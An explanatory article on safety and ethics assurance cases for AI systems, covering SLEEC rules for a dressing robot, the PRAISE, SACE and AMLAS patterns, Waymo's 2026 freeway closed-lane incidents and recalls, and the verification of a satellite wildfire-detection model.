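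Such a result covers only the design, and it assumes that the robot detects every fall. If the detector misses one, nothing triggers the rule, so the robot still complies with it even though the user is on the floor. The same happens if the user refuses all monitoring, takes off the smartwatch and has the cameras switched off. The designers would need a separate rule for that refusal. For example, the robot could explain the risk, accept the decision, and offer a daily phone call from the support team instead. Evidence for this rule would include trials of whether users understood the explanation and whether the robot stopped monitoring them.

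Calinescu and colleagues also want developers to be willing to cancel the project if stakeholders can't agree on the rules, or if the robot would need abilities that nobody can build or afford. They consider cancellation in either case a positive outcome.

Even with SLEEC rules, a dressing robot needs a wider argument. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, notes that a comprehensive ethical review of the entire system is still essential. The rules for a dressing robot mostly govern how it treats its user. They can support claims about harm and autonomy, but even a perfect set would not show that users, carers and visitors share the benefits and risks fairly.

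### Whether safety can be traded away

Some safety engineers may dislike placing safety under an ethics claim. If a maker can weigh injuries against independence, convenience and cost, it might find a clever argument to justify a robot that hurts people. Keeping safety separate would make it harder to excuse an injury by pointing to benefits elsewhere.

Habli and colleagues reply that, since such trade-offs are often unavoidable, a safety case should state them openly so that others can challenge them and accept them where appropriate. Traditional safety engineering also involves trade-offs, such as weighing risk against cost in the ALARP test. Habli and colleagues also point out that safety depends on the other principles. If people cannot effectively overrule a machine, for example, human oversight becomes a weaker safeguard.

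The structure of PRAISE offers some protection, because the maker has to argue separately that the robot does not cause unjustified harm, and only tolerable remaining risks should enter the weighing. But Porter and colleagues accept that a risk may be justifiable because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding. A maker could therefore use the robot's benefits twice, first to argue that bruises are tolerable and then to argue that the overall distribution is fair.

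Setting limits on physical injury before anyone discusses benefits would be a firmer safeguard. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a related idea for a care robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The robot has nine SLEEC rules, but its response to a patient's severe physical problems belongs in its basic programming, outside those rules. Habli and colleagues are right that hiding a trade-off does not prevent it, but making it visible helps only if somebody with the power to stop the deployment examines it.

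### Who designs the argument

Porter and colleagues fix the four principles and most of the argument's structure in advance, but want the people affected to help fill in the template and check the result. They call this a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods. Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) also extends safety-style arguments to wider ethical, social and legal questions, but Habli and colleagues describe it as a bottom-up alternative. In bottom-up approaches, the people directly affected help design the argument itself. Burr and Leslie embed the argument in a way of running projects that supports inclusive, participatory deliberation.

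The choice between a fixed template and a bottom-up process could matter for the dressing robot. PRAISE treats dignity as part of respect for autonomy. People who have had strangers dress them might think dignity is the main issue, and in a bottom-up process they could make it a claim of its own. But with that process, each project's argument may be structured differently, which makes a regulator's job harder. Participants might also forget people who are absent, such as visitors, who are unlikely to attend a design workshop. A maker who uses PRAISE has to ask whether any group bears only risk. For this reason, the fixed template looks like the better starting point, provided that its users can change it. Porter and colleagues expect participation to lead to revisions.

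### Evidence of a fair distribution

To show that the dressing robot's benefits and risks are fairly distributed, the maker would need results for each group, because averages can hide poor results for some of them. Useful evidence might include injuries and failed dressing attempts for users with different disabilities, records of whose instructions the robot overrode, and carers' hours before and after the robot was introduced. Interviews could show how much independence or privacy matters to users. The maker would also need comparable figures for human carers, though Porter and colleagues warn that these may be scarce.

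Porter and colleagues also admit to larger gaps. There are no settled ways to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or limits on autonomy, and nobody has established how much anxiety or lost privacy is tolerable. They suggest recording the uncertainty in the matrices and considering it during the deliberation. The scope of the argument is also unsettled. It could include the people who mine the robot's minerals or label its training images, and even future generations. Leaving them out keeps the work manageable, but they fear this could become "a form of wilful myopia".

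Better methods exist for detecting unequal performance in a model. Habli and colleagues note that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to reveal unfair treatment of people who have several of them. They describe a technique that scores each data sample by how common it is, since a model is more likely to misclassify unusual samples. Engineers look for features that the unusual samples share, then collect or generate more data like them. For the dressing robot, the technique might reveal that the cameras track limbs poorly in older users who wear a sling, but it would not show whether those users benefit enough to make up for the extra risk.

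The first case study of PRAISE on a real system had a similar gap. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the pattern to Dora, an AI system that telephones NHS patients for routine consultations, such as check-ups after cataract surgery. The evidence for Dora's performance was fairly strong. Judged against an ophthalmologist who did not know its recommendations, it correctly flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not (its specificity). In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. A justice argument would also have to cover the other 273 calls. If those patients were more often deaf, confused or less fluent in English, the system might save time overall while serving them worse.

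The pattern helped the team discover that Dora posed unexpected risks to frontline clinicians, particularly to their autonomy, and the team made these risks a priority for evaluation. Porter and colleagues had said that finding issues other methods miss would be one sign that PRAISE works, so this result is modest evidence that it does. The findings were interim, and the team included employees of Ufonia, the company that makes Dora.

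## Driverless cars: arguing that the whole system is safe

People can weigh a machine's remaining risks against its benefits in an ethics argument only once those risks are known. In the BIG Argument, engineers identify them in the system safety argument, which follows the SACE pattern. For a driverless car, the system includes the brakes, maps and remote support staff as well as the software that recognises pedestrians.

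Driverless cars make a good example because their mistakes happen in public. In 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove into freeway construction zones and closed lanes at least 24 times, and in November California banned the company from the state's freeways. Waymo has its own method for building safety cases, and there is no sign that it uses SACE or the BIG Argument, but the public records are detailed enough to show which parts of a SACE argument these events would challenge.

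### Inside and outside the operating context

The top claim of the system argument is that "{AI System (AIS)} is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". For a car, this includes the period after every software update. The two supporting claims are that the car is sufficiently safe inside its operating context and that it is sufficiently safe outside it.

Engineers therefore have to define the operating context first. Car companies call the core of it the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed the car for. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve this domain. The DMV approved a larger one for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then asked a second state regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan for it. Habli and colleagues also include the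 social and organisational setting in the operating context, such as staffing levels. For a driverless taxi, this might cover how many remote assistants are on duty at night.

A narrow operating context makes it easier to argue that the car is safe within it. For example, a team that excludes snow doesn't need evidence about driving in snow. But snow can start to fall while the car is on the road, which takes the car outside its operating context, so the team still has to argue that the car will detect the change and respond safely.

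Waymo had this kind of problem with floods. In May 2026 the company reported a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, even if the water was too deep to cross. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as a temporary remedy. Tighter limits reduce the chance of meeting a flood, but the car still needs to respond safely to one it detects when the forecast is wrong.

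*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for trains still at the concept stage and describes SACE as a method for "complex but known" domains. A railway fits that description better than a public road, where a team can never list everything a car will meet. A safety case for a car therefore depends more on the claim about safety outside the operating context.

### From a hazardous scenario to a tested car

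Inside the operating context, the team argues for safety one hazard at a time, as in the lift example. It looks for hazardous scenarios, which combine a situation with something the car does or fails to do. These can be surprisingly specific. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A team might have listed "officer signals to the car" without considering that a van could drive between them. The team has to address gaps like this in its confidence argument for the list of scenarios.

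For each scenario, the team writes safety requirements for the system and constraints on how it operates. Together they form the safe operating concept, a description of what the car must do, and where and when it may do it, to stay sufficiently safe. For a driverless taxi and a closed freeway lane, the concept might include these two entries:

- Requirement: the car does not enter a lane that cones, signs or police have closed.
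- Constraint: the company does not send cars onto a stretch of freeway with planned roadworks.

The constraint is easier to check, but it fails if a road crew starts work without telling anyone. The requirement covers that case only if the car recognises the closure, and it can conflict with other requirements. For example, if debris blocks the car's lane and the next lane is closed, the car should not swerve to avoid the debris, so the safe operating concept has to specify which requirement takes priority.

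The team then refines the requirements through each level of the design, from the whole car down to individual components. Suppose the car travels at 65 mph (29 metres per second), takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 14.5 metres before it brakes and 29² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 84 metres, while braking. To stop in time, it must recognise the closure from at least 99 metres away. If the software needs another second of images to identify the cones reliably, the distance rises to about 128 metres.

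The engineers can now give the camera model its own requirement, such as detecting a line of cones at 130 metres in the dark. If no available model can do this, they can, for example, limit the car to 50 mph near roadworks, which would cut the required detection distance to about 83 metres. The pattern requires a justification at each level that the new requirements still control the original hazard, because a camera model can pass every test of a requirement that was wrong.

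Finally, the team verifies the parts and the complete car, since parts that work separately can still fail in combination. The team needs several kinds of test because each has limits. A simulator can repeat a closure thousands of times, but only with the cones and weather that somebody modelled. A test track has real cones but offers few layouts. Public roads provide real layouts, but closures occur irregularly and a failed test could kill a road worker.

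### Monitors and backups

A learned model will sometimes be wrong, so engineers try to design the rest of the system to tolerate its errors. Redundancy means using more than one component for the same job. Diversity means building those components differently, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all. Software can then compare their outputs and take a vote.

A monitor checks a component and intervenes when something appears wrong, like the one that blocks sudden turns on Habli and colleagues' drone. In a related design, the monitor measures the AI component's performance and switches to a traditional function if it drops below a threshold. The traditional function may adapt less well to gusts of wind, but engineers know how to verify it. Aircraft have used such designs for many years.

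The drone's monitor only compares a number with a limit, so it can reject a violent turn without working out the ideal command. Monitoring a car's perception is much harder. To detect that the camera model has missed a pedestrian, a monitor would need the ground truth, meaning the correct answer about what is in the image. People can supply this during testing by labelling the images, but nobody does so on the road. And if the monitor could reliably find every pedestrian, the car could use it in place of the camera model.

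Engineers have to rely on indirect signs instead. A monitor can compare the cameras with a laser scanner, or check whether an object vanishes from one image to the next. Disagreement between sensors is a good reason to slow down, although it doesn't show which one is right. Agreement can be falsely reassuring, because both can make the same mistake. If two detectors each miss 1 closure in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same closure 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as an unusual arrangement of cones, both miss about 1 in 200. A team that claims redundancy makes the system safer therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent.

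Cars also lack a good fallback. The drone can switch to an older kind of stabiliser, but no simple, well-understood function can drive a car through traffic. The usual fallback is to pull over or stop. Stopping in a busy freeway lane is dangerous, so a perception monitor that raises too many false alarms could make the car less safe.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

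Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The new software addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

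The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that a road crew had closed with cones.

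That last date is uncertain. A state spokesperson gave 5 November for what appears to be the same incident on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The difference matters because the cars would not yet have had the update on 5 November. The recall notice's date of 9 November seems more likely, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, also places the incident in the previous week.

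Around the same time, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on California's freeways. It called the company's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

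Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November it had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

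### Which claims the closures challenge

If Waymo had a safety case in the SACE pattern, these events would count against claims in several parts of it:

| Part of the argument | Evidence from the closures |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, but roadworks are common on freeways |
| Hazardous scenarios | The cars had trouble with ramp signs, gaps between cones and a moving police roadblock |
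| Safe operating concept | The software sometimes gave other hazards priority over staying out of a construction zone |
| Requirements on components | The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone |
| Verification | Incidents continued after the June and November updates |
| Safety outside the operating context | Some cars kept driving after they had entered a closed lane |

Closures count against the safety case even if they were outside the operating context, because the team would then have to show that cars recognise them and respond safely, and these cars did not do so reliably. TNW disputes that closures were outside it, calling construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". That seems right for ordinary roadworks, though a moving police roadblock is much rarer.

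The two causes that Waymo gave belong in different parts of the safety argument. Failing to recognise cones is a perception problem, which the team could trace to a requirement on a model and then to the model's training images. Choosing a closed lane to avoid another hazard is a problem with the safe operating concept or the software that implements it. A better camera model would not solve that problem, because the car could recognise every cone and still drive between them.

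The evidence about verification is the most worrying, because by October Waymo had known about this hazard for six months and had released software specifically to control it. Its tests had evidently not represented real closures well enough. The update may still have helped. If Waymo's cars passed far more closures in the autumn than in the spring, the number of mistakes per closure could have fallen. Judging this would require a count of the closures that cars handled correctly, which a safety case should contain.

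A similar problem arose with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

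None of this shows that Waymo's cars are unsafe on city streets, and the DMV did not ban them there. Removing freeways from the operating context is a reasonable way to fix the argument. The team no longer needs to claim that the cars can handle freeway closures, but it does need to show that no car will end up on a freeway by mistake.

### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Waymo's cars have a good overall record. In September 2026, the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The distance was 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against roughly 1,025 for human drivers.

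In an independent study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one is for injury crashes and the other for crashes in general, but both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers.

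That claim is different from the claim that a car will stay out of a closed lane. A count of injury crashes does not distinguish between a car that stops at the cones and one that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone. Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so those incidents would not add to the count.

Rare situations also barely affect an average. Suppose 1 mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway closure, and the cars crash there at 100 times the average human rate. That would add 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1% of the human rate, to the cars' overall rate. Waymo's figure would fall only from 82% to 81%, even though road workers at the closures would face a very high risk.

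The lack of injuries in the autumn incidents is weak evidence too. If each closed-lane incident had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in eleven incidents (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, eleven incidents without an injury therefore cannot rule out an injury risk of nearly one in four. The calculation is valid only if the incidents were independent. If three cars entered the same closure on the same night, the evidence is even weaker.

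The safety record also varies by city and by type of road user. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall figure. Loupia notes that Waymo's advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but someone repairing a freeway at night faces different dangers from a pedestrian at a crossing.

The average still matters when deciding whether to keep the cars in service. If a regulator bans them and passengers switch to human drivers, more people could be hurt overall. This would be a strong objection to banning Waymo from all of California, but it is weaker against a ban on freeways alone, because Waymo could still provide most of its service where its record is good. To use this objection against a freeway ban, Waymo would need crash figures for freeways alone and evidence about how its cars behave at closures.

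### How the industry builds its safety cases

Earlier accidents had already pushed driverless car companies to explain why their cars were safe. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, suspended its driverless taxis in San Francisco after a series of pedestrian injuries. By then the industry had a standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Several companies have also described their own approaches:

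- UL 4600 prescribes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to contain, as *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) puts it. It has long lists of topics to address, including maintenance, interaction with people and measures of safety in service. It does not set a pass mark for safety.
- Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, published a framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below this are claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The last of these concerns the company as well as the vehicle.
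- Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The aim is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, from its driving behaviour and from its operation in service.
- The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, which Wagner and Carlan of the consultancy Edge Case Research published in 2024, offers argument templates and strategies to help companies build a case in line with UL 4600.

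Like SACE, these approaches all treat the vehicle as part of a larger system, and none counts a model's test score as proof of safety. UL 4600 is better for checking that a team has not missed a topic. SACE gives a clearer route from a hazardous scenario to a requirement on a particular component. It also separates safety inside the operating context from safety outside it, which makes it harder to exclude a difficult situation from the argument by defining it as out of context. The advantage of the company frameworks is that they can draw on data from real roads, because the companies run fleets.

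Ethics gets less attention in the industry's approaches than in the BIG Argument. UL 4600 excludes from its scope the acceptance criteria for ethical aspects of a vehicle's behaviour. Wagner and Carlan list ethical considerations among the things that make these cases difficult. Waymo's top claim includes an ethical judgement because it uses the term "unreasonable risk", which car safety standards define partly by society's moral values. But neither Waymo's nor Aurora's top claim mentions fairness. SACE does not cover fairness either, and the BIG Argument addresses it in the ethics argument above SACE.

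Freeway closures show why the extra layer could matter. Passengers get a faster journey when driverless taxis use the freeway, but road workers are in danger if a car drives through the cones. In a PRAISE argument, Waymo would have to list the workers as a separate group and explain what they gain. It could argue that they too benefit from safer traffic on their way to work. The workers should be asked whether that is enough, since an 82% reduction in injury crashes across the whole fleet does not show whether they would accept the risk.

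## A satellite that detects wildfires: from hazard to tested model

Once a learned model has requirements from the system argument, engineers follow the AMLAS pattern to show that the model meets them. Habli and colleagues illustrate safety requirements with a satellite that detects wildfires.

The satellite comes from ACTIONS, a demonstration project by the University of York and two companies, Craft Prospect and Global Surface Intelligence. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) used AMLAS to set out a safety case for the machine learning model nearly two years before the BIG Argument appeared. The paper does not cover the safety case for the whole alert system or include an ethics argument.

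The satellite takes an image every five seconds as it passes over Oregon. A neural network on board labels each pixel as fire or not fire. If it detects a fire, the satellite sends a text alert with the location to a ground station, which passes it to the fire service. Processing images on board saves time because an image takes up 20.4 megabytes and an alert only 5 kilobytes. The satellite would need a full eight-minute pass over the ground station to send about 30 images, but could send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds. NASA's existing service, the Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), can take up to 51 hours to report a fire, mostly because its satellites may return to an area only every two days.

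### From two hazards to four requirements

The team identified two hazards. The emergency services might miss a wildfire, giving it time to grow, or respond to a fire that does not exist and be unavailable for a real one. Frequent false alerts could also lead operators to ignore genuine ones or switch the system off.

The team wrote four system requirements to control these hazards and turned three of them into requirements on the model:

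| Hazard | System requirement | Model requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate an active wildfire within 200 m of its true position | Mark no point as fire 6 or more pixels (180 m) outside the real fire |
| Missed fire | Warn the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed fire | Detect 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite images | Detect 95% of real fires above a standard intensity threshold |
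| False alert | Raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | Make no more than 52 false detections a month |

The robustness requirement is that the model must meet its other three requirements in all the land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons within its operating context. That context excludes deserts, the sea, night-time and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

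Most of the figures come from FIRMS, which misses about 5% of fires and is accurate to about 200 metres. The three-hour limit is more ambitious than what FIRMS achieves. Donnell (2022), in *Requirements and design considerations for edge applications on EO missions*, notes that FIRMS needs up to three hours from the moment a satellite observes a fire, regardless of when the fire started. Copying an established service is a reasonable way to decide what risk is acceptable, provided the new system does the same job in the same place.

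### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the argument about a model into six stages. It provides an argument pattern for each stage and describes the evidence a team needs to fill it in.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the system requirements allocated to it | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role | The system requirements may themselves be wrong |
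| Requirements | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the system's requirements | Expert review, simulation | A measurable target can leave out something that matters for safety |
| Data management | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data requirements, a log of how the team made the data, checks on the result | Rare conditions are missing or labels are wrong |
| Model learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Development log, internal tests | The model does well only on data like its training data |
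| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers did not see | Independent tests, sometimes mathematical proof | The tests are too few, too easy or too alike |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the working system | Integration tests, monitoring, a log of expected errors | The simulation differs from real operation |

A team can go through the stages several times. If verification reveals a fault, for example, the team may have to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

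Hawkins and colleagues call the wildfire case the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. That is doubtful, because *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system months before Hawkins and colleagues submitted their paper. The 2021 AMLAS guidance mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for models that learn by trial and error. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi's *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025) is a journal version of the method.

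### Weak points in the satellite's requirements

In the scoping stage, the team assigned the three-hour limit to the whole system rather than to the model, because it depends mainly on orbits and communications. That makes sense, but it means the system could miss the limit even with a perfect model. The safety case describes eight satellites, but according to Donnell, meeting the limit with a single ground station would take 188. Even 188 would not be enough after dark, because the model works only in daylight and a fire that starts at dusk would go unreported until morning.

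The limit on false alerts is too generous. FIRMS averages 52 false alerts a month across the United States, but the team allows the same number for Oregon alone. The 95% detection target leaves no margin for failures elsewhere in the system. If the model detects exactly 95% of fires and the radio link loses 1% of the alerts, the system reports only about 94%.

The AMLAS guidance warns of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can specify for a model. In its example, misreading a 40 mph speed limit sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, but a simple accuracy score counts both errors equally. The wildfire requirements have the same weakness, because they count a missed fire beside a town the same as one in an empty valley.

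In *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management*, Hawkins (2023) names requirements and data as the hardest parts of assuring a learned model. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) still warn that traditional approaches to requirements may not suit machine learning.

### Four qualities of data

AMLAS requires a team to specify the data as carefully as the model. It asks for four qualities:

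- Relevant data match the operating context. The wildfire images had to show the right kinds of land, from a similar height and angle and in the same format as the satellite's own images.
- Complete data cover the range of conditions in that context. The team wanted images for every combination of land, fire, cloud, time and season, as well as images without fires.
- Balanced data have a suitable number of examples of each condition, which need not be an equal number. Most pixels in satellite images show no fire, so the team included extra images with fires in the development data.
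- Accurate data have correct labels. Each label had to cover the entire fire and extend no more than six pixels beyond it.

The team used Landsat-8 satellite images of South America from 2018, plus some of Oregon. It concluded that the data covered the required conditions and were well balanced, which is hard to confirm without counts. The conditions in scope are five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five cloud levels, three times of day and four seasons. They make 1,800 combinations, and some of those, such as a small fire under heavy cloud in a winter city, must be very rare.

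A more serious problem was that software had produced the labels from the satellite readings and nobody had corrected them by hand. Hawkins and colleagues knew that the software sometimes mistook intense heat in cities for fire. A model trained on these labels could make the same mistake, and a test that used the same kind of labels would count the mistake as correct.

### Finding the examples a model rarely sees

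Counting images works only for conditions the team has thought to list. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019) presents a way to find unusual examples without such a list. Habli and colleagues suggest this method for detecting unfair treatment of small groups.

The method uses the last layer of artificial neurons before a network's output. For each class, such as "cat", the engineers count how often each neuron becomes active across the training images. When the network classifies a new image, they add up that class's counts for the neurons the image activates and divide by the total for all neurons. Suppose three neurons have counts of 90, 60 and 50 for cats. An image that activates only the first and third scores (90 + 50) ÷ 200, or 0.7. A low score means the image has little in common with the training images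 for that class.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 0.87% of all test images but 11.2% of those with unusually low scores (40 out of 356). On photographs of cats and dogs, the error rate was 10.5% overall and 20.5% for low-scoring images. Volunteers who compared low-scoring images with high-scoring ones could often say what was unusual. They noticed pale cats and fours with a closed, triangular top, which made up only 6% of the fours in the training data.

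Besides collecting more images of the rare kind, engineers can send low-scoring images to a person for a second opinion once the model is in service. The wildfire team does not report using this method. It would not have corrected the labels for hot cities, because a mistake that is common in the training data does not look unusual.

### Developing and verifying the model

The first version of the model used 128 by 128 pixel tiles and missed significant areas of fire. The team switched to 48 by 48 pixels, partly to give the model more examples of fires cut off by the edge of a tile. To score each output against its label, the team divided the area that both marked as fire by the area that at least one marked as fire. This score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The team calculated the same score for the pixels without fire and took the mean of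 the two, which averaged 0.93 over 1,000 test tiles.

The team counted 8 missed fires and no false detections in these tiles, and concluded that the model had found 99.2% of fires. There are two reasons for caution:

- The 0.8% miss rate is per tile. It equals the miss rate per fire only if every tile contains a fire. If only 160 of them did, 8 misses would be 5%, the most that the requirement allows.
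- The team counted a false detection only if the score for the pixels without fire fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the model could mark 23 pixels of an empty tile as fire without failing. On the ground, that is a false fire of about two hectares.

For verification, people from another organisation collected new images without telling the developers which contained fires. They chose places to represent each type of land, such as New Zealand for temperate rainforest and greater Tokyo for cities. This independence matters because developers who know the test images can fix the model for those images without fixing the general fault.

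Every urban image failed, each with many false detections. The faulty labels may well be the cause, though the team does not say so. The team proposed recording these failures in the safety case as a limit on use. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the project's own account of using AMLAS, concludes that the system should not be deployed in heavily built-up areas. One other image failed because the model put the fire in the wrong place, and the team could not explain why.

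That is an honest response, and it shows the value of independent testing, since the internal tests had found no false detections. But the model's requirements included cities in its operating context. Removing them makes the claim about the model easier to support but leaves the system without a detector where a fire could threaten the most people.

The people who collected the verification images used FIRMS to find places with known fires, so the test also could not show whether the model detects fires that FIRMS misses.

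### Testing the model inside the system

Hawkins and colleagues had not deployed the model on a satellite. They ran it on the kind of hardware it would use in space and simulated passes over Oregon with real Landsat-8 images. They had hoped to compare the results with FIRMS, but its satellites had observed the area at a different time. Instead, people inspected the images, in which active fires appear bright blue. Some pixels were dull blue, so the team judged the results in three ways:

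| Standard of judgement | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The model made 921 detections, so it missed fewer than 1% of fires by any of these standards. False detections are a bigger problem. Hawkins and colleagues say that the model met the limit of 52 by the generous and moderate standards and "marginally missed" it by the critical one. But the critical count, 96, is nearly twice the limit. The limit also applies to a month, whereas these detections came from one simulated pass. Two such passes would exceed it even by the moderate standard.

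Comparing rates may be fairer, because the pass had a lot of fires. About 1% of FIRMS detections in the United States are false (52 out of roughly 5,000 a month). For the new model, the rate was about 3% by the moderate standard and 10% by the critical one. A year earlier, Donnell reported 53 false detections by a moderate standard and called the requirement only partly met, which seems the better verdict.

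The model can't distinguish an uncontrolled fire from one lit on purpose, so it will raise alerts for fires that need no response. The team planned for this by having the satellite send a small image with each alert, which an expert on the ground can check. This helps the system make up for a weakness in its model, but the safety case would then need evidence that experts can judge the small images correctly and quickly.

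### How many test fires are enough

The wildfire case compares measured rates with targets but does not calculate how strongly the tests support them. The following illustrative calculation is not from the safety case.

If a team wants 95% confidence that its model detects at least 95% of fires, a model below that target should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test. A model that detects exactly 95% of fires has a 0.95ⁿ chance of detecting all of n test fires. This chance is 5.1% for 58 fires and 4.8% for 59, so the team needs 59 test fires with no misses.

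If the team is willing to accept one miss, it has to add the chance of missing exactly one fire:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. The team must choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts with 59 fires and adds another 34 when the model misses exactly one, a model at exactly 95% has about a 7.5% chance of passing overall.

Both numbers assume that the test fires are independent, so that detecting one fire doesn't change the chance of detecting the next. Suppose the 59 images show only six large fires, and the model either detects a fire in every image of it or misses it in every image. The team then has six independent results instead of 59. Six successes out of six support a detection rate of only about 61% at the same confidence (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The wildfire team cut its tiles from larger images, so several tiles could show the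 same fire. For a related model that maps burnt land, the project took samples from distinct fire events to reduce this problem.

The test fires also have to be representative of the fires the satellite will encounter. Suppose the model detects 99% of fires in ordinary conditions but only 50% under thick cloud, and one fire in ten burns under thick cloud. Its overall detection rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%, which is below the target. If the team tested only in ordinary conditions, it would measure 99%, and adding more images of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong number.

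The robustness requirement calls for many more test fires, because the model has to reach 95% across the whole range of conditions. Testing each of the five land types separately would take 5 × 59 = 295 fires without a miss, and testing all 1,800 combinations of conditions would take 106,200. A team couldn't collect that many, so it has to argue that some conditions don't affect the model or that results for one condition apply to another.

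### When the best model depends on the weather

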